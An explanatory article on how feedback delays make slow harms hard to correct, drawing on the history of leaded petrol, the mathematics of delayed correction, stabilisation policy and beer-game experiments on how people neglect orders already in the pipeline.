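# Feedback Delays and Human Misperception of Dynamic Systems in Correcting Slow Harms

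## What does it mean to correct a harm by feedback, and where do delays come in?

To correct a harm by feedback, people compare the actual state of something with the state they want, act to reduce the difference, and then check again. A slow harm is damage that builds up over years and is hard to see in any one period, such as the warming from carbon dioxide or the loss of a skill that people have handed over to AI systems. Many people expect societies to correct slow harms by feedback. They think that if a harm comes gradually, people will notice it while it is still small and keep it within bounds through a series of small adjustments.

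The MIT management scholar Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, pointed out that a rule of acting on the observed gap works without detailed knowledge of the system. If the first response is too weak, the gap remains and people act again. If it is too strong, a gap opens in the other direction and they pull back. They don't need a correct theory of the harm in advance, which is a large advantage when forecasts are poor. But the gap they see today reflects earlier conditions, and their response to it will take effect only after a further delay.

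### Stocks, flows and loops

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down over time, such as water in a bathtub, carbon dioxide in the air or the number of trained surgeons in a country. A flow is the rate at which something enters or leaves a stock. For the bathtub, the flows are the tap and the drain, and the arithmetic is:

new stock = old stock + inflow − outflow

If the tap runs at 10 litres a minute and the drain takes 6, the tub gains 4 litres a minute. Turning the tap down to 8 still adds 2 litres a minute, and the level starts to fall only when the tap runs at less than 6. *Modeling the dynamics of complex systems*, a 2026 paper on mathematical models in animal nutrition, describes stocks, such as the water in the tub, as the source of a system's inertia and memory, because an intervention can change only the flows, such as the tap and drain, and the stock then follows gradually.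 This matters for slow harms because people are often hurt by a stock, such as lead in a child's body, while a regulator can change only a flow, such as lead leaving exhaust pipes.

In a feedback loop, a change in a quantity has effects that in turn change that same quantity. In a balancing loop, those effects oppose the original change. For example, a thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools below the setting and off once the room has warmed. In a reinforcing loop, the effects add to the original change. When petrol ran short on the US east coast after Superstorm Sandy in 2012, drivers rushed to fill up before the stations ran dry, which made the shortage worse. Sterman (2015), in *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, quotes one man who was waiting in a half-mile line with his tank three-quarters full. Correcting a harm means running a balancing loop, sometimes against a reinforcing loop that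 is making the harm grow.

Gain is how strongly a corrector responds to an observed error. Suppose a tank holds 60 litres and its owner wants 100. With a gain of one half per minute, the owner adds 20 litres in the first minute, 10 in the second and 5 in the third. With a gain of one tenth, the owner adds only 4 litres in the first minute. High gain looks better here only because each litre reaches the tank immediately.

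Corrective actions often take effect only after a delay. The actions already started whose effects have not yet arrived are called the supply line. In a shower, the supply line is the water already in the pipe. A bather turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further, and a few seconds later gets scalded. Sterman illustrates this with two tasks that follow the same rule. Someone hammering a nail hits it, checks whether it is flush, and hits it again if not. This works very well because each blow shows its effect immediately. A diner who applied the rule in a restaurant would order dinner, check for hunger, and order again every time the waiter passed, stopping only when the first plate arrived. By then, many unneeded dinners would be on the way. The diner would have overshot, which means passing the target by continuing to correct after already doing enough.

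The hammerer, the diner and the thermostat all use error-driven correction, meaning they act only after a gap has appeared. Anticipatory correction acts on a forecast of the gap before anyone can observe it. A cook who turns off an electric ring a few minutes early, knowing that the coils will stay hot, is anticipating. Forecasts can be wrong, so anticipatory correction sometimes wastes effort on preventing a harm that was never coming. Error-driven correction avoids that waste but allows some harm, and the amount depends mainly on how long the whole process takes.

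### The five parts of the correction lag

The correction lag is the time from the start of a harm to the effect of the remedy. Economists describe a similar delay in government attempts to steer employment and output. An account from the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian organisation, divides that delay into three parts: the time before a problem appears in statistics, the time between recognising it and changing policy, and the time the new policy takes to affect the economy. Slow harms need a finer division because noticing a change and finding its cause are separate tasks, which different people may do decades apart.

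A leaking roof illustrates all five parts. The owner sees a stain on the ceiling (detection), works out that it comes from the roof and not from a pipe (attribution), agrees to pay for a repair (decision), and waits for the builder to come and finish (implementation). Then the plaster dries (response). Water keeps coming in during the first four parts, so a delay in any of them leaves more to dry at the end. The parts can overlap; for example, an owner who suspects the roof may call the builder before being sure.

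### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol shows the same sequence on the scale of a century. Tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking, went on sale in American petrol in 1923. UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme, announced the end of leaded petrol for cars worldwide in 2021, when Algeria stopped using it. Two accounts supply most of the dates in between: Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a history for the European Environment Agency, and Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, by the two officials who drafted the first American health rule on the subject. Where one part ends and another begins is partly a matter of judgement, but for the United States a fair reading is this:

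| Part of the lag | Begins | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1923: leaded petrol goes on sale | 1965: the geochemist Clair Patterson publishes evidence that lead in people is far above natural levels | 42 years |
| Attribution | 1965 | 1979: a study links children's lead levels to lower IQ; 1986: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concludes that lead in petrol causes lead in air | 14 to 21 years |
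| Decision | February 1972: the EPA proposes a limit | March 1976: an appeals court upholds it | 4 years |
| Implementation | 1976 | 1995: the phase-out is complete | 19 years |
| Response | From 1976: blood lead falls | Unfinished: old lead remains in soil | 50 years so far |

Detecting the additive's slow harm took 42 years, but feedback led people to act on its acute effects within months. In October 1924 workers at a New Jersey plant began hallucinating, and five of them died within days. New York State banned the fuel, and by May 1925 the manufacturer had suspended sales while experts studied it.

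The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned of the slow harm at the time. In a speech that *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates to 21 April 1925, he said that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government recognized the danger. The officials who heard this forecast wanted evidence of harm that had already occurred. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to the manufacturer, argued that 27 months of public use should have been long enough for poisonings to appear. The expert committee spent seven months studying 252 garage workers, drivers and factory hands and found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might lead to a different conclusion and urged further study. According to Needleman and Gee, the Public Health Service never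 did that work, and industry funded and ran all the research on the additive for the next 40 years.

Some of the 42 years came from the way lead accumulates and some from who controlled the research, but a single case can't show how much each contributed. The delay also involved an apparently honest technical mistake. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading toxicologist, found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in Mexican farmers who lived far from any factory. He concluded that such levels were natural and therefore harmless. But both groups carried lead from human activity. Pollution had already raised the levels he used as a baseline, so comparisons against them showed no gap to correct.

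Researchers were still working out the cause of the harm when the remedy began. In the early 1970s most specialists blamed old paint for children's lead poisoning. The EPA based its first proposal on a formula linking lead in air to lead in blood, then dropped the formula because the data behind it were weak and relied instead on measurements of lead in dirt and dust near roads. Bridbord and Hanson point out that before the phase-out, virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so researchers could not have identified the effects of lower levels. Waiting for that evidence before acting would have failed, because only the phase-out could produce it.

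The decision took four years even with a willing agency. The EPA proposed its rule in February 1972, revised the proposal in January 1973, and issued the final version that December, after a court had given it 30 days to decide. Three judges set the rule aside in January 1975. The full court reversed them in March 1976 and held that regulation under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". In the terms used here, the court was permitting anticipatory correction, although little of the harm was still a prediction 53 years after the first sale.

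How quickly countries cut lead varied with political will. Britain and Germany both decided in 1971 to reduce the lead in petrol. Germany reached 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976, on schedule. Britain planned to reach 0.4 in 1976 but postponed the cut, and decided on 0.15 only in 1981. In the United States, carmakers were also fitting catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants. Lead ruins these converters, so some of the decline in lead would have come without any health rule, as old cars left the road.

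Lead fell quickly in blood but very slowly in other stocks. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead going into American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. By 1999–2002 the share of young children with blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre had dropped by 98%, partly because of cuts in lead from food and paint. The correction came late but was a big success. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (Cerling, Fernandez and Smith, 2026) reports that lead in Utah residents' hair averaged about 50 parts per million in the 1970s and 0.5 in 2020–2024. Levels kept falling for more than 30 years after leaded petrol was gone. The study had only 47 samples, from an area that also lost two large smelters, so it cannot isolate the share of the decline due to petrol.

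Lead levels fall even more slowly in soil. In New Orleans, the median soil level fell from 99 to 54 milligrams per kilogram over about 15 years, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025) report in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* that old petrol lead still accounts for roughly 30–40% of the lead in London's airborne particles. The body also stores lead in bone and can release it decades later, for example during pregnancy. Correction removed most or all of the stock of lead, but the damage it had already done to children's brains is mostly permanent.

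### What delay does, and what people add to it

Two things went wrong in this history. First, lead accumulates and its effects appear late, so even a perfectly rational regulator who acted only on observed harm would have acted after many children had absorbed it. Second, Hayhurst reasoned badly from the facts he had, treating 27 months without visible poisonings as strong evidence about a poison that builds up over years.

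In his work on supply chains, Sterman makes a closely related distinction between "operational" causes of instability, which would affect even rational managers, and "behavioral" causes, which come from flawed rules of thumb and emotion. He argues that they need different remedies. For example, limits on petrol purchases should ease the problem if drivers are queuing as a rational response to a real shortage, but may convince more drivers to join the queue if the cause is panic.

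The study of both questions grew out of control engineering. During the Second World War, Jay Forrester worked at MIT on servomechanisms for radar antennae and gun mounts. These devices compare a machine's actual position with the commanded one and move the machine to close the gap. In 1956 he moved to MIT's new management school. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, Forrester recalls that people from General Electric told him there that they were puzzled by their appliance plants, which would run three or four shifts and then, a few years later, lay off half the staff. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* places the plants in Kentucky and gives the cycle as three years. The business cycle was not a fully convincing explanation. Forrester asked how they made hiring and inventory decisions, wrote columns for inventories, employees and orders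 in a notebook, and calculated the numbers week by week. He found that employment could swing even when incoming orders stayed constant.

That notebook page was the start of system dynamics, the study of how stocks, flows, feedback loops and delays produce behaviour over time. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, judges Forrester's 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics* to be the field's founding work. Forrester's simulation combined the delays in the plants with the rules their managers actually used, so it did not show how much better a cleverer manager would have done. Sterman later used experiments to study the human side, including a simulated supply chain called the Beer Distribution Game. He gave the name "misperceptions of feedback" to people's systematic neglect of delays, accumulations and the effects of their own past actions. Measuring that neglect requires knowing how well a flawless corrector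 could do under the same delay.

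## When does a delay make correction overshoot, oscillate or fail?

Suppose a town is short of 100 nurses, and training a nurse takes two years. The council enrols enough trainees to replace the nurses who retire, plus extra trainees in proportion to the shortage. Even if it counts its nurses perfectly and stays committed to fixing the shortage, it can end up with too many nurses and then too few, because the extra nurses who qualify today were enrolled in response to the shortage two years ago.

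Let x be the error (here the shortage, with a surplus counting as negative), k the gain, and τ, the Greek letter tau, the delay. The council's rule is then

x′(t) = −k · x(t − τ)

The left side is how fast the error is changing now. The right side is the gain times the error τ years ago, with a minus sign because the correction reduces the error. At a gain of 0.5 a year, a shortage of 100 makes the council enrol extra trainees at a rate of 50 a year.

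### How strong can a correction be?

What happens next depends on the gain multiplied by the delay, kτ. If kτ is below 1/e, or about 0.37, the error shrinks smoothly to zero. Between 0.37 and π/2, or about 1.57, it overshoots and swings back and forth, but each swing is smaller than the last. Above 1.57 the swings grow. With a two-year delay, the return is smooth for gains up to 0.18 a year and the swings grow for gains above 0.79. Working through the town's rule step by step gives these results, counting from the day the first extra nurses qualify:

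| Gain per year | kτ | What happens to a shortage of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | Falls to 70 after 2 years, 45 after 4 and 28 after 6, with no surplus |
| 0.5 | 1 | Reaches zero after 2 years, becomes a surplus of 50 after 4, then a shortage of 24 in the ninth year |
| 0.79 | 1.57 | Settles into swings of constant size, with a cycle of about 8 years |
| 1 | 2 | Becomes a surplus of 150 after 3 years, then a shortage of 208 in the seventh year |

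The lower threshold marks where a smooth return stops being possible. In a smooth return, the error shrinks at some steady rate r. The correction arriving now responds to an older error, which was larger by a factor of e^(rτ), where e is about 2.718. The equation therefore holds only if r = k·e^(rτ), or k = r·e^(−rτ). With a two-year delay, r = 0.25 requires a gain of 0.15, r = 0.5 requires 0.18, and r = 1 requires 0.14. The required gain peaks at 0.18, so a corrector with a higher gain can't produce a smooth return at any rate.

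At the upper threshold, the swings neither shrink nor grow. A steady wave changes fastest as it crosses zero, a quarter of a cycle after its peak. If the delay is also a quarter of a cycle, the strongest correction, ordered at the peak, arrives when the error is zero and pushes it as far to the other side. The cycle therefore lasts 4τ, or eight years for the town. A wave of height A and cycle length 4τ crosses zero at a speed of A·π/(2τ). The correction supplies a speed of k·A, so k must be π/(2τ). Lessard explains the general version of this calculation that engineers use, in which the longest delay a loop can have without becoming unstable is its phase margin (its spare timing, measured as an angle) divided by its crossover frequency (the frequency at which the loop passes a wave on at its original size).

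*Delay differential equations for the spatially-resolved simulation of epidemics* (2021) shows both thresholds in a model of COVID-19. In the model, people leave the infected group at a rate that depends on how many were infected some days earlier. When the combined rate of recovery and death was about 0.106 per day, the swings died out with a 10-day delay and grew with a 15-day delay. Lowering the rate to 0.1 with the 15-day delay, which gives kτ = 1.5, produced swings of almost constant size.

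### What if the harm feeds itself?

Overworked nurses may quit, so a shortage can make itself worse. A surplus may also feed itself, if well-staffed wards attract nurses from elsewhere. Adding a growth rate a gives

x′(t) = a · x(t) − k · x(t − τ)

Now the corrector has to outpace the growth without overshooting. It succeeds exactly when aτ is below 1 and k is above a but below a ceiling that depends on aτ. The ceiling is θ/(τ·sin θ), where θ is the angle between 0 and π for which θ·cos θ/sin θ equals aτ. Hayes published the first complete account of these conditions in 1950, according to *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021). Nishiguchi's *Stability region and critical delay* (2021) gives a newer proof.

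Something that grows at rate a doubles every 0.69/a years, so the condition aτ < 1 means that the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. For a harm that doubles every five years, that is 7.2 years. The range of workable gains narrows quickly as the delay approaches this limit:

| Delay, in doubling times | aτ | Workable range of kτ | Strongest gain ÷ weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 growth | 0 | 0 to 1.57 | no lower limit |
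| 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 1.42 | 5.7 |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.27 | 2.5 |
| 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 1.13 | 1.5 |
| 1.30 | 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 1.44 | 1 | none | – |

Suppose the town's shortage grows by itself at a rate of 0.25 a year, so that aτ is 0.5. The gain must then be between 0.25 and 0.63 to close the shortage. At a gain of 0.2, the town trains more nurses every year, but the shortage still grows, eventually by about 8% a year, because new resignations outnumber the extra graduates. At 0.7, the correction overshoots, and the same growth then enlarges the surplus. If the shortage did not grow by itself, a gain of 0.7 would work, though slowly.

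Counting the corrections already under way gives a rough explanation of why no gain works once the delay exceeds 1.44 doubling times. When the error is changing slowly, these corrections add up to kτ times the error, where k is the gain and τ is the delay. To stop the growth, k must be at least the growth rate a. So when aτ reaches 1, at a delay of 1.44 doubling times, even the weakest gain that could stop the growth has put enough corrections under way to cancel the whole error, and the corrector keeps ordering more.

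A delay just inside the limit is still risky. *Feedback Systems*, a standard textbook (Åström and Murray, 2008), puts the practical limit on aτ at about 0.3, or 0.43 doubling times, if the loop is to keep a modest margin of safety. It also shows that, with any controller that stabilises such a system, some pattern of measurement error is amplified by at least e^(aτ), the factor by which the harm grows during one delay. So with a delay of one doubling time, the controlled quantity can be off by at least twice the measurement error.

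Harms that fade by themselves are much easier to correct. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010), where a quantity decays at a rate of 1 and the delay is also 1, the gain can reach 2.26 before the swings grow, compared with 1.57 without the decay. Nishiguchi proves that if the natural rate of decay is at least as large as the gain, no delay can make the correction unstable. This would favour gradual correction for a pollutant that breaks down within months, but count against it for a skill shortage that drives away the people who could teach the skill.

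### How much harm happens during the lag?

A stable correction can still come too late. No choice of gain can undo the harm done before the remedy takes effect, and the amount of that harm depends on how it grows over the correction lag.

If a product injures 100 people a year, a 10-year lag costs 1,000 injuries and a 20-year lag costs 2,000. If the yearly number starts at 100 and doubles every five years, a 10-year lag costs about 2,200 injuries and a 20-year lag about 10,800. The general formula, for a starting rate h, a growth rate a and a lag L, is

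total harm = h · (e^(aL) − 1) / a

When harm grows exponentially, more than half of the total occurs in the last doubling time before the remedy. Cutting the lag by one doubling time therefore prevents more than half of the harm, however long the lag was. A measurement sensitive enough to detect the harm at half the level has the same effect, because the remedy can come one doubling time earlier.

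Even a steady flow does growing damage if it accumulates. If a factory leaks one tonne of a lasting poison into a lake each year, the lake holds 10 tonnes after 10 years and 20 after 20. If the yearly damage is proportional to the amount in the lake, the total damage by the time the leak stops is proportional to the square of the delay in stopping it, so doubling the delay quadruples the damage.

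If crossing a threshold does irreversible damage, the corrector has to keep the first peak below it. In the nurse example with a gain of 0.5, the surplus peaks at 50 and later dies away. If a surplus of 40 would close the nursing school for good, this correction fails even though the system eventually returns to balance.

For a growing harm, this puts a deadline on everything that comes after detection. If the harm doubles every five years and people can first detect it at one-eighth of the irreversible level, they have three doublings, or 15 years, for attribution, decision, implementation and response together. A faster response later can't make up for missing the deadline. If nobody knows what the irreversible level is, people may find out only by crossing it.

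### Can prediction make up for the delay?

The council's mistake was to respond to the present shortage and forget the trainees already enrolled. It could instead subtract them and respond to the shortage it expects once they qualify. With a gain of 0.5, the shortage would then stay at 100 until the first extra trainees qualified and halve every 1.4 years after that, with no surplus. In theory, subtracting the trainees prevents a surplus at any gain. The beer game experiments examine how often people actually remember to count the supply line.

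The engineer Otto Smith generalised this idea in 1957. His controller, the Smith predictor, contains a model of the system. It runs the model without the delay to estimate what its actions so far will eventually achieve, and bases its next action on that estimate. It also delays the model's output by τ and compares it with the real measurement. Any difference must come from an outside disturbance or a mistake in the model, and the controller feeds the difference back as a correction. Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, argues that this kind of compensation is intrinsic to controlling delayed systems and a natural extension of ordinary feedback.

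Prediction removes the overshoot only to the extent that the model is right, and it doesn't remove the delay. The town still has the full shortage for two years, and it can't respond in advance to a wave of retirements it did not foresee.

Suppose training takes three years but the council believes it takes two. After two years it stops counting trainees as in training, although they have a year left, and orders replacements. Solving the equation for this case shows that the swings grow at gains above about 1.6 a year, whereas with the correct delay every gain was safe. Ignoring the supply line would still be much worse, because with a three-year delay the swings would grow at gains above 0.52. The council may also misjudge the strength of the remedy. If the remedy is up to twice as strong as the model assumes, the predictor remains stable at any gain, but if it is stronger than that, a high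 enough gain produces growing swings. So a corrector who doubts the model should use a lower gain than the model recommends.

Correcting a self-feeding harm requires a much better model, because the corrector has to project the harm's growth across the whole delay. Over three doubling times, a small error in measuring today's harm becomes an error eight times as large. If the harm actually doubles four times in that period instead of three, the projection will be half the true figure. Smith's original design doesn't work for such systems because small discrepancies inside the controller grow along with the harm, so engineers use modified versions.

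There is also a limit when the delay isn't known exactly. Ringh (2018) reports that when a system has one self-feeding tendency, which grows at rate a, no fixed linear controller can stabilise it across every delay from zero to a maximum above 2/a, or about 2.9 doubling times. This limit is twice that of the simple proportional rule. *A closed-loop LTI SISO system with an unstable open-loop plant*, a conference paper, reports that controllers can stabilise such systems at longer delays. But a controller that relies on one particular delay fails if the actual delay is different.

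### The same problem in economic policy

Economists met this problem in the 1950s, when governments were trying to smooth booms and recessions. A. W. Phillips, an engineer turned economist at the London School of Economics, treated government policy as a controller acting on the economy with a lag. In *Stabilisation Policy in a Closed Economy* (1954), he combined three kinds of response to a gap in production. The proportional response depends on the present gap, the integral response on the gap added up over time, and the derivative response on how fast the gap is changing.

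The proportional response alone may leave part of the gap in place if the cause persists. The integral response keeps building until the gap is gone, but it can carry the correction past the target. The derivative response eases off while the gap is closing, which damps the swings, but it also reacts to noise in the statistics. In 1957 Phillips published a second paper on how the timing of lagged responses affects stabilisation.

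Milton Friedman needed no model of the economy for his argument. He made it in *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability*, which the Future of Freedom Foundation dates to 1951 and which appeared in his *Essays in Positive Economics* in 1953. Let X be the fluctuations in national income that would occur without the policy, and Y the fluctuations that the policy adds. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how unstable each one is. The variance of the total is

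var(X + Y) = var(X) + var(Y) + 2r · s(X) · s(Y)

where s is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and r is the correlation between the two, from −1 for perfectly opposed to +1 for perfectly in step. A policy with no systematic relation to the disturbance has r = 0 and simply adds its own variance. If the policy's effects are as large as the original fluctuations, r must be below −0.5 for the policy to do any good. If they are half as large, −0.25 is enough.

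Even a fairly short delay can remove a policy's benefit. Suppose a policy would perfectly cancel an eight-year business cycle if it arrived on time. If its effects come 16 months late, r is −0.5 and the economy is exactly as unstable as with no policy. If they come two years late, the variance is double what it would be with no policy. A weaker policy is safer when the timing is doubtful, though it does less good when the timing is right.

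Whether actual governments meet the condition in Friedman's formula depends on how long their lags are and how well they forecast. In a 1961 article excerpted by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), Friedman argued that politics makes discretionary policy slower than automatic responses, because governments are reluctant to reverse a measure that has turned out to be wrong. Mistakes then tend to persist from one period to the next. Someone could accept the mathematics and still favour active policy if they thought forecasts were good enough to keep r well below the threshold.

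### Where the equations stop applying to societies

The equations above are linear, so doubling the error doubles the response, without limit. Beyond the threshold, they predict swings that grow forever, which real swings don't do. Lecture notes from Florida State University simulate a population whose growth depends on how crowded it was one time unit earlier. With the growth parameter at 1, the swings die out. At 2, past the threshold of 1.57, they settle into a permanent cycle that repeats about every five time units. The linear theory correctly predicts the threshold but can't predict how large the swings eventually become.

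Many quantities also have a floor. In the epidemic model, long delays sometimes produced a negative number of infected people, which is impossible. For a harm such as an invasive weed, overshooting may only mean spending more than was needed to eliminate it. The upper limit on the gain matters most when overcorrection causes its own damage, as when a nursing surplus leads a town to close its training school. The lower limit applies with or without a floor, because a correction weaker than the harm's growth fails.

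Remedies also have limits. Åström and Murray describe a car on cruise control that meets a hill too steep for its engine. The throttle is fully open, so the measured error no longer affects it, but the integral part of the controller keeps adding up the shortfall in speed. When the car regains its speed, the controller holds the throttle open for a long time and the car overshoots. A regulator with a fixed budget or too few inspectors may likewise be unable to respond more strongly just when the harm is growing fastest.

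A single fixed τ is another simplification. Some nurses qualify early and others drop out, and a new rule may affect large firms years before small ones. *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (2014) shows that when delays are spread out, the exact threshold for stability can depend on the shape of the spread as well as the average delay.

The hardest difference to allow for is that people, unlike a room with a thermostat, anticipate corrections. Nurses may move to a town because they have heard it is hiring, and firms may cut pollution before a rule takes effect or rush to build before it does. Stephen Turnovsky's review of the field since Phillips, *Stabilization Theory and Policy*, discusses two forms of this problem. The first is the Lucas critique, which holds that people change their behaviour when a policy rule changes, so a model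 fitted under the old rule may predict badly under the new one. The second is time consistency. A government may announce the best plan today and have good reason to abandon it later, and people who expect that won't act on the announcement. In a society, announcing a correction can therefore shift both a and k, making the correction easier or harder.

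## What does the beer game show about people who must act under delay?

The town that was short of nurses could avoid a surplus by subtracting the trainees it had already enrolled. The beer game tests whether people make this subtraction. MIT developed it to teach management students about economic dynamics, and by the 1980s thousands of people had played it, from high school students to chief executives. Sterman turned it into an experiment by recording what players ordered and comparing their costs with those a good corrector could achieve under the same delays.

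Four people run a supply chain. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Each week, every player ships what the next one down has ordered and decides only how much to order (or, at the factory, how much to brew). Because orders take time to travel up the chain and beer takes time to travel down, the retailer, wholesaler and distributor wait at least four weeks for what they order, and longer if their supplier has run out. The factory always waits three weeks for what it brews.

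Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing a customer a case costs $1.00 a week. Each player puts a dollar into a pot, which goes to the team with the lowest total cost. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

The game starts in balance, with 12 cases in each player's stock and four cases a week moving through the chain. The only outside disturbance comes in week 5, when customer demand rises to eight cases a week and stays there. Sterman told the players that the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that nobody would run down their stock as the end approached.

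He collected 48 games over four years, played by MIT students and company executives. The players kept their records by hand, and he discarded every game with serious accounting errors, which left 11 games and 44 players. The discarded games tended to have slightly larger swings and higher costs, so the results probably make the players look a little better than they were.

### What the players did

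The average team's cost was $2,028. To find out how much was avoidable, Sterman simulated the game with four players who all followed a simple ordering rule, and searched for the settings that cost least. The best settings cost $204, about a tenth as much, although the simulated players had no more information than the real ones. So the delay alone explains only a small part of the cost. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the players, because Sterman chose the settings knowing how demand would change, and each real player had to cope with three others who ordered badly.

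Stocks and orders swung in a cycle of about 21 weeks. As their stocks ran down, players ordered more, but the beer took weeks to come and they fell further behind. At the worst point, usually between weeks 20 and 25, the average player owed 35 cases. Then the deliveries arrived, and within a few weeks average stock peaked at 40 cases.

The swings also grew as they moved up the chain, which researchers call the bullwhip effect. Customers never ordered more than eight cases a week. On average, the retailer's orders peaked at 15, the wholesaler's at 19, the distributor's at 27 and the factory's at 32.

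After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew demand climbing to a peak of between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsing. Many were shocked to see the real figures, and some didn't believe them. They had blamed customers for swings they had caused themselves. This mistake was understandable for the three players who saw only their neighbour's orders, since those orders did swing. But it led many of them to propose better forecasts of customer demand, and even a perfect forecast would not have kept players from ordering too much if they forgot about their earlier orders.

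### The ordering rule

Sterman proposed that players decide on their orders roughly like this:

order = expected loss + k · (desired stock − stock) + m · (desired supply line − supply line)

The expected loss is the amount the player thinks customers will take this week, and ordering that much keeps the stock where it is. The next term, the stock adjustment, closes the gap between the stock the player has and the stock the player wants, with gain k. The last term, the supply-line adjustment, does the same for beer on order. If the result is negative, the player orders nothing.

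The ratio m/k is the share of the supply line that the player counts. At a ratio of 1, a case on order reduces the next order as much as a case in the warehouse does. At 0, the player ignores each order until it arrives.

Sterman estimated these numbers for each player. On average, players corrected 26% of a stock gap each week and counted 34% of the supply line. Only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of it. In the simulation with the lowest costs, the simulated players counted all of the supply line and corrected the whole gap every week.

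The rule explained 71% of the variation in the average player's orders. When Sterman replaced the players with simulated ones that followed their estimated rules exactly, costs fell by only about 5%, so erratic decisions added little. Most of the cost came from players consistently following a poor version of a reasonable rule.

A small example shows how neglecting the supply line leads to too many orders. Suppose a player is 12 cases short, corrects 65% of the gap each week and waits three weeks for deliveries. Leaving aside the orders that replace normal sales, the player places these extra orders before anything arrives:

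| Week | Ignores the supply line | Counts 34% of it | Counts all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Total | 23.4 | 18.6 | 11.5 |

A player who ignores the supply line orders almost twice what is needed. A player who counts a third of it, as Sterman's players did on average, still orders about 1.5 times the shortfall.

The factory player in a team called Grizzly behaved almost exactly like the one in the first column, correcting 65% of the gap each week and ignoring the supply line. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases a week to 20, this player's orders rose from 4 to 50. The factory's stock later reached 69 cases, just as the distributor, who also had too much beer, cut its orders to about 5 cases a week.

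The factory player in another team, Suds, corrected 35% of the gap each week and counted the whole supply line. This player faced a harder test, because the distributor's orders peaked at 50. But the factory's orders rose only 85% as much as the distributor's, and they started to fall before the backlog peaked, since enough beer was already on its way. One careful player in an unstable chain therefore reduced the swings in the distributor's orders instead of amplifying them.

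A single corrector's swings start to grow when the gain multiplied by the delay exceeds 1.57. Grizzly's factory player was past that limit, at 1.95. The average player had a gain of 0.26 and a delay of four weeks, which give 1.04, so one such player alone would overshoot and then settle down. Much of the damage came from putting four players in a row, where each one exaggerated orders that the player below had already exaggerated.

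### Is neglect of the supply line the right explanation?

Some of the amplification in this game would occur even with perfect players. When demand doubles to eight cases a week, the retailer has to order more than that for a while, because stock has run down during the delay and the supply line has to double too. The wholesaler can't tell whether this jump is temporary, and may reasonably prepare for more.

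Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed this reason for amplification. They told 44 business students at the University of Minnesota that customers would order between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely, and kept this on the board throughout the game. They also paid every team according to its costs, so a team that could not win still had a reason to try. Under these conditions, the best policy is to set a target for combined stock and supply line and then pass on incoming orders unchanged, so the swings should not grow.

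The variance of orders did grow at 27 of the 33 links between neighbouring players, and the factories' variance was 5.4 times the retailers'. All 44 students gave the supply line less weight than the stock they had on hand. On average, an extra case in stock cut the next order by 0.24 cases, while an extra case on order cut it by only 0.03. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that the students counted about 13% of the supply line, even less than Sterman's players did.

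Croson and Donohue also ran an informal version with members of a professional logistics association. Fifteen of the 16 players they analysed underweighted the supply line, about as much as the students did. But the variance of orders grew only 2.3 times from retailer to factory. Many of these players already knew the game, and four teams is a small sample. Still, the result suggests that people can neglect the supply line and keep the swings in orders fairly small, for example by reacting less to each change in incoming orders.

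Another possible explanation is that players lack information. A player whose supplier has run out can't tell when an order will arrive, so it makes some sense not to count on it fully. In a second experiment, Croson and Donohue showed another 44 students a chart of everyone's stock and backlog, updated each week. The variance of orders fell by 52% for distributors and 37% for factories, but by less than 10% for retailers and wholesalers. Players further up the supply chain seem to have used the chart to anticipate orders. But 42 of the 44 still underweighted the supply line, so missing information helps explain the size of the swings in orders better than it explains why players neglect the supply line.

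The benefit of sharing stock information may also be smaller than this experiment suggests. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives results from two later repetitions with human players. The median variance of orders fell from 30.9 to 19.8 at one university, which was barely statistically significant, and from 20.5 to 17.6 at another, which was not significant.

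Players might also order too much because they distrust their partners. Someone who expects the supplier to panic has a good reason to hold extra beer, even if nobody else would have panicked. Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, call this uncertainty coordination risk. They tried two ways of dealing with it, one of which was to give players extra stock as a buffer. According to the working-paper version, both reduced the bullwhip effect without eliminating it, and neither reduced players' neglect of the supply line. So distrust probably makes the swings worse, but players neglect what they have already ordered for some other reason as well.

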